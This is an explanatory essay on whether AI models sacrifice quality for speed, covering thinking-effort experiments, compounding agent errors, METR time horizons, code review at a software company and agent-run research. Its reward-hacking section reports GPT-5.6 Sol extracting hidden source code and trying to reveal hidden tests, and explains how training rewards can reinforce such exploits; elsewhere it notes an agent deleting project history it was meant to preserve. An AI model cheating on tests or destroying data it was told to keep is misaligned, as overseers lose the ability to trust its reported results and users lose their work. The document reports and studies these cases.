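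The objection is weaker for Opus 4. Its accuracy on the fruit questions also fell when the researchers set the amount of thinking, using a token limit and instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". They compared the average results for each instruction, and a model's confusion on a question can't affect which instruction it received. But the instruction itself may have affected its accuracy, because telling a model to think very hard about two pieces of fruit could suggest a trick.

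Software can also force a model to keep reasoning without instructing it to think hard from the start. Whenever the model produces the marker that ends its chain of thought, the software replaces it with the word "Wait". Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, did this with two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

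Average accuracy was highest with up to two forced continuations, 6.9% above normal for the smaller model and 9.0% for the larger. With many more, the models became unstable and repeated themselves, and accuracy fell. The software decided when these chains could end, so confusion can't explain their extra length. The experiment therefore supports the view that too much thinking can cause errors. It also suggests that these models normally stopped a little too soon, since a little extra thinking helped.

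Metel and colleagues then let the model look back at only the question, its first round of thinking and the shortest additional round. The smaller model's accuracy stayed about 14% above normal even when the software allowed 100 rounds or more. The damage seems to come largely from the accumulated text, which may contain contradictions and failed approaches. A model might be able to think for a long time without losing accuracy if it could discard its bad ideas. However, the two models are very small, and nobody had trained them to continue past the point where they would normally stop.

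### An eye-chart test

Extra thinking can help one model and slightly hurt another on the same task. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, gave four chatbots the eye charts that opticians use for people who can't read. Each chart shows rows of the letter E turned in different directions, and the chatbot has to say which way each E faces. The table gives the results for three of the chatbots.

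| Chatbot | Accuracy, Fast | Median time, Fast | Accuracy, Thinking | Median time, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 8 s | 96.6% | 85 s |
| GPT | 97.0% | 70 s | 93.3% | 104 s |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 11 s | 64.4% | 46 s |

Claude, the fourth, improved only from 76.3% to 78.9%. On the chart where all the Es pointed up, it misread every letter in Fast mode, usually as pointing down. With thinking, it got only 35.1% of them right.

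Grok's results fit the speed claim. In Fast mode, 73% of its errors were saying that an E faced right, as the letter normally does. Wasif and colleagues suggest that models default to the orientation most common in their training images when they are unsure, and that thinking lets them work out the shape instead. If so, Grok's quick answers repeated a pattern from its training data that slower answers corrected, and the same errors fit both the copying claim and the speed claim.

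GPT had little to gain from thinking because its first reading was nearly always right. In 80% of its errors with thinking, it said that a letter pointed up. Wasif and colleagues' interpretation is that thinking may sometimes have led it to abandon a correct answer.

The times are rough because people measured them with a stopwatch, and they include time taken by the chat window as well as by the model. The researchers did not always record which version of a model they used. "Fast" also means different things at different companies, since GPT in Fast mode took almost as long as Grok did with thinking.

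### Which problems repay extra thinking

Thinking helps most on problems a model solves some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length and accuracy of many attempts at the same questions. Models were usually right on easy questions and usually wrong on the hardest ones, however long their reasoning was. Length mattered mainly on the questions in between, where accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer.

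That comparison could again reflect confusion, but experiments that change the effort setting support it. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), high effort raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but did not help on the easiest third. The gain over all 160 problems was under four points, so an average can hide a large benefit on hard problems.

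How hard a task is depends on the model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. Going from low to extra-high effort raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6%. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%, still well below GPT-5.5's score at low effort. For someone who can choose the model, switching to a better one may improve answers more than waiting longer.

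Once a model can solve a problem reliably, extra thinking mostly wastes time and money. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 passed all five checks on a business-software task at every effort setting. It took about three and a half minutes and cost $1.00 at low effort, compared with nearly 18 minutes and $4.37 at extra-high. Sun and colleagues found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks a model solved at every setting. Some of the money went on extra checking, with Claude Sonnet 5 carrying out nearly twice as many checks at high effort as at low effort on tasks it passed at both.

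Those checks don't always catch important mistakes. In one task, GLM-5.2, an open model, did more checking at maximum effort but deleted part of a project's history that it was supposed to preserve. At lower effort, it left the history alone and passed.

Thinking longer is also unlikely to supply a fact the model never learned or correct a detail it misread in a picture. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) conjectures this after sorting 8,230 answers to questions about images. Answers with perception or knowledge errors usually went wrong early in the reasoning and were about as long as correct ones. Answers with reasoning errors went wrong later and were much longer.

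On *CaveBench* (2026) questions about physical devices, higher effort raised the OpenAI model Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *CaveBench* suggests one explanation, which is that longer thinking may take a model further from the right answer if it builds on a misreading. This may apply to Gemini, which got most of the questions wrong at either setting.

Longer reasoning also risks exceeding the amount of text a model can hold at once. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of work with company data, found that GPT-6 and Claude models improved at every step up in effort, but Qwen 3.8 Max scored 26.3 at medium effort and 24.4 at high. Qwen can hold less text than the other models, so it reaches its limit sooner.

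Sun and colleagues found that letting models choose how much thinking effort to use from the task description had no consistent advantage over choosing at random. Starting at the lowest effort and trying again at the highest only after a failed check worked better. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 88.6% of the time with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and the method cost 17.4% less. Part of the gain presumably comes from having two attempts, and the method works only where there is a reliable checker.

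## Whether fast output holds up in long tasks and under human review

Most of the tests so far ended in a single answer. Writing a program or a research paper takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. For this kind of work, developers build agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. Agents usually work faster than people, so testing the claim that AI systems give up quality for speed means asking whether the finished work is good and whether anyone has time to check it.

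### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes them 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen probability s:

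longest task = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% reliable per step can complete a 69-step task half the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable can complete a 693-step task half the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single answers, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue that small improvements are worth paying for. Neither conclusion is certain to hold, because the formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that its error rate stays the same throughout the task.

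Agents can often repair their mistakes. For example, a coding agent can look for the bug when its program crashes. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Sinha and colleagues tested the other assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without a chain of thought. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

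To find out why, the group rewrote the record of earlier turns to include wrong totals at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the record contained no errors, so the length of the text caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the record was correct, but they also made more mistakes when it contained errors.

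Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to predict likely text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. If so, this is a form of copying from the model's own earlier work instead of from its training data.

The Qwen3 models did not have this problem when they used a chain of thought. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. It may also have helped that the software removed their chains of thought from earlier turns. Removing earlier turns from the record helped the models that answered directly, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

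Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers when it answered directly, whereas DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100, and GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. These are 2025 models and the task is artificial, but the results show that answering quickly greatly reduced quality.

### How long a task agents can finish

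METR, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents on tasks that people have also done. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is expected to complete 80% of the time. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

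The table uses figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied from METR's data file in October 2026. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
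| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time, but it could succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour or less.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the 50% figure for Mythos is above that limit. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 61 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones.

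The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than compounding errors alone would produce. If errors occurred at a constant rate and longer tasks only had more steps, the 50% horizon would be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon. The ratios in the table range from 4.3 to 10.3.

Differences between tasks of the same length probably explain much of this. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance of succeeding at every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

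An agent's failures on long tasks often recur when the task is rerun, and the user may not know in advance which tasks it always fails.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than METR's chart does.

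AI models also did poorly on a test of professional work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026) covers eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, and gave models up to eight hours per task. The best model scored 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the test, that model was Claude Opus 5.5, and every model scored zero in law. But companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks, and safety filters lowered some of the scores. The test also doesn't show how models compare with professionals, who might fail many of the tasks too.

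In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which extended its measurements to much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

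### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also finish quickly by passing the test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

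Sol's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

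Reinforcement learning explains this behaviour more directly than copying does. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a programming task during training. One attempt solves the problem, three exploit a bug in the tests, and twelve fail. If the checker doesn't distinguish the exploits from the real solution, it rewards all four passing attempts, and each gets an advantage of about +1.7 under the GRPO formula. Three of the rewarded attempts reinforce the exploit and only one reinforces solving the problem, so the agent will probably cheat more often next time, even if no text in its training data recommended cheating.

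A model could still learn ways to cheat from pretraining text and learn from rewards when to use them. Public code includes programs with hard-coded answers, and security researchers write about how to extract hidden files. Training text also explains why a model knows what a hidden test is. But METR keeps many of its tasks private, so Sol is unlikely to have found written instructions for cheating on them.

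METR did not trace Sol's cheating to particular rewards, and it notes that the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. To establish the cause, an experiment would have to train the same model with and without exploitable tests. Some evidence suggests that models treat exploits as part of the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that in 72% of reward hacking episodes, the model's chain of thought contained an explicit justification for what it was doing.

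In this case, a checker that accepts both real and fake solutions causes both the fast answer and the bad one. Giving the agent more time might not help. Sun and colleagues found that Sol read the saved fix on a programming test far more often at extra-high effort than at low effort.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

Programmers normally submit a change as a pull request, which lets colleagues review the code before merging it into the shared project. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

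The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't merely splitting their work into smaller pieces.

How much of the increase AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it and the most productive ones started early. The researchers (He and colleagues) therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using colleagues' output to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think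 these methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a review containing a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
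| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total than before. But if these percentages apply to the same months as the 3.1-fold increase, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, because the unreviewed share grew from 11% to 32% while the total also grew.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. A high merge rate is also weak evidence of quality when reviewers have become less thorough. A better sign is how often developers later revert, or undo, a change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

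These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and a confusing design may never lead to a revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with the 1.8-fold growth the researchers estimated for all pull requests on the same basis. The data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired new AI mistakes or old human ones.

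An earlier study, which shares a researcher with the company study, looked at a different kind of quality in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. It found faster output in the short term and more complex code in the long term. The two results are compatible because complex code can work correctly, so nobody reverts it, and still make every later change harder. The settings also differ, since the company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, while volunteers maintain much open-source software. Even within the company, AI adoption was associated with a 44% increase in output in newer code but only a 12% increase in code from before 2022, and the 12% increase could have been due to chance.

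Other studies that He and colleagues cite found different effects on speed. In controlled experiments on isolated tasks, developers worked 21% to 56% faster with AI, but experienced open-source developers in a 2025 study were 19% slower. The age of the code and how long developers had used the tools may explain part of the difference. The evidence on quality is also mixed. One controlled experiment found that code written with AI was no harder for later developers to maintain.

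A count of pull requests doesn't show whether customers got better software. The company could have met its target by producing twice as much work of much less value, and the merge and revert rates might not show it.

Some open-source projects also review AI-assisted code less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests reached a decision without an explicit review. Projects approved this work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from people who did not own the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in over 2,000 open-source repositories belonging to AI developers or containing AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted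 the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

### Research without an automatic score

Software can be judged partly by tests and records of reverts, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work that only an expert could judge. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished AI research papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

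The agents did all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to fix a bug in the agent software. The agents repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Reviewers gave both papers clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data, the unclear writing and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

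The agents also worked too quickly, though they had the time and money to do better. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to justify doing so, and used less than half of their budget for running the model.

This supports the speed claim in a limited way, since more time would have helped only if the agents had been able to use it well. AI reviewers rated the work as poor, and many of their criticisms matched those the human reviewers later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Their own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but it might have rejected a good paper too, so this doesn't show that it could recognise good research.

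Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. When the results didn't support claims that would have made their papers more attractive, the agents abandoned those claims. This contrasts with Sol's behaviour in METR's tests, though the models and tasks were different.

The study includes only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have favoured their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so the weakness was not unique to Claude. Still, agents might do better on research that needs less originality.

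### Where checking becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a change to a program takes five hours to write and one hour to review. Five programmers working eight-hour days write eight changes a day, which keeps one full-time reviewer busy. If AI cuts the writing time to half an hour, they write 80 changes a day and need ten reviewers. The team can slow down, hire reviewers, review less carefully or let software do the reviewing.

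The company that He and colleagues studied relied mostly on software to review changes, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically. How safe this is depends on how well an AI reviewer catches an AI author's errors. The experiments on voting showed that models often make the same mistakes, so a second model may approve the first one's errors.

Checking limits some work more than other work. METR investigated AI research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly assisted human researchers. This is compatible with the failures Kirgis and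 colleagues saw, because people at Anthropic still chose what to work on and judged the results.

Even there, work did not speed up equally at every stage. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the rate of progress increased. The two figures cover different periods, and people may overestimate their own productivity. But a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or decide what its result means.

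Checking is likely to be slowest where wrong answers take a long time to discover, as in medicine. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis may have to judge it by its explanation, because the patient's outcome could be unclear for months. In the experiments on school-level word problems, very small models could give right answers with invalid steps. If the same happens with diagnoses, a doctor could reject a correct diagnosis because its explanation is bad, or accept a wrong one because its explanation is convincing. To avoid both mistakes, the doctor has to work through the case independently. If that takes half an hour, getting the model's answer in a second instead of a minute saves little time overall.
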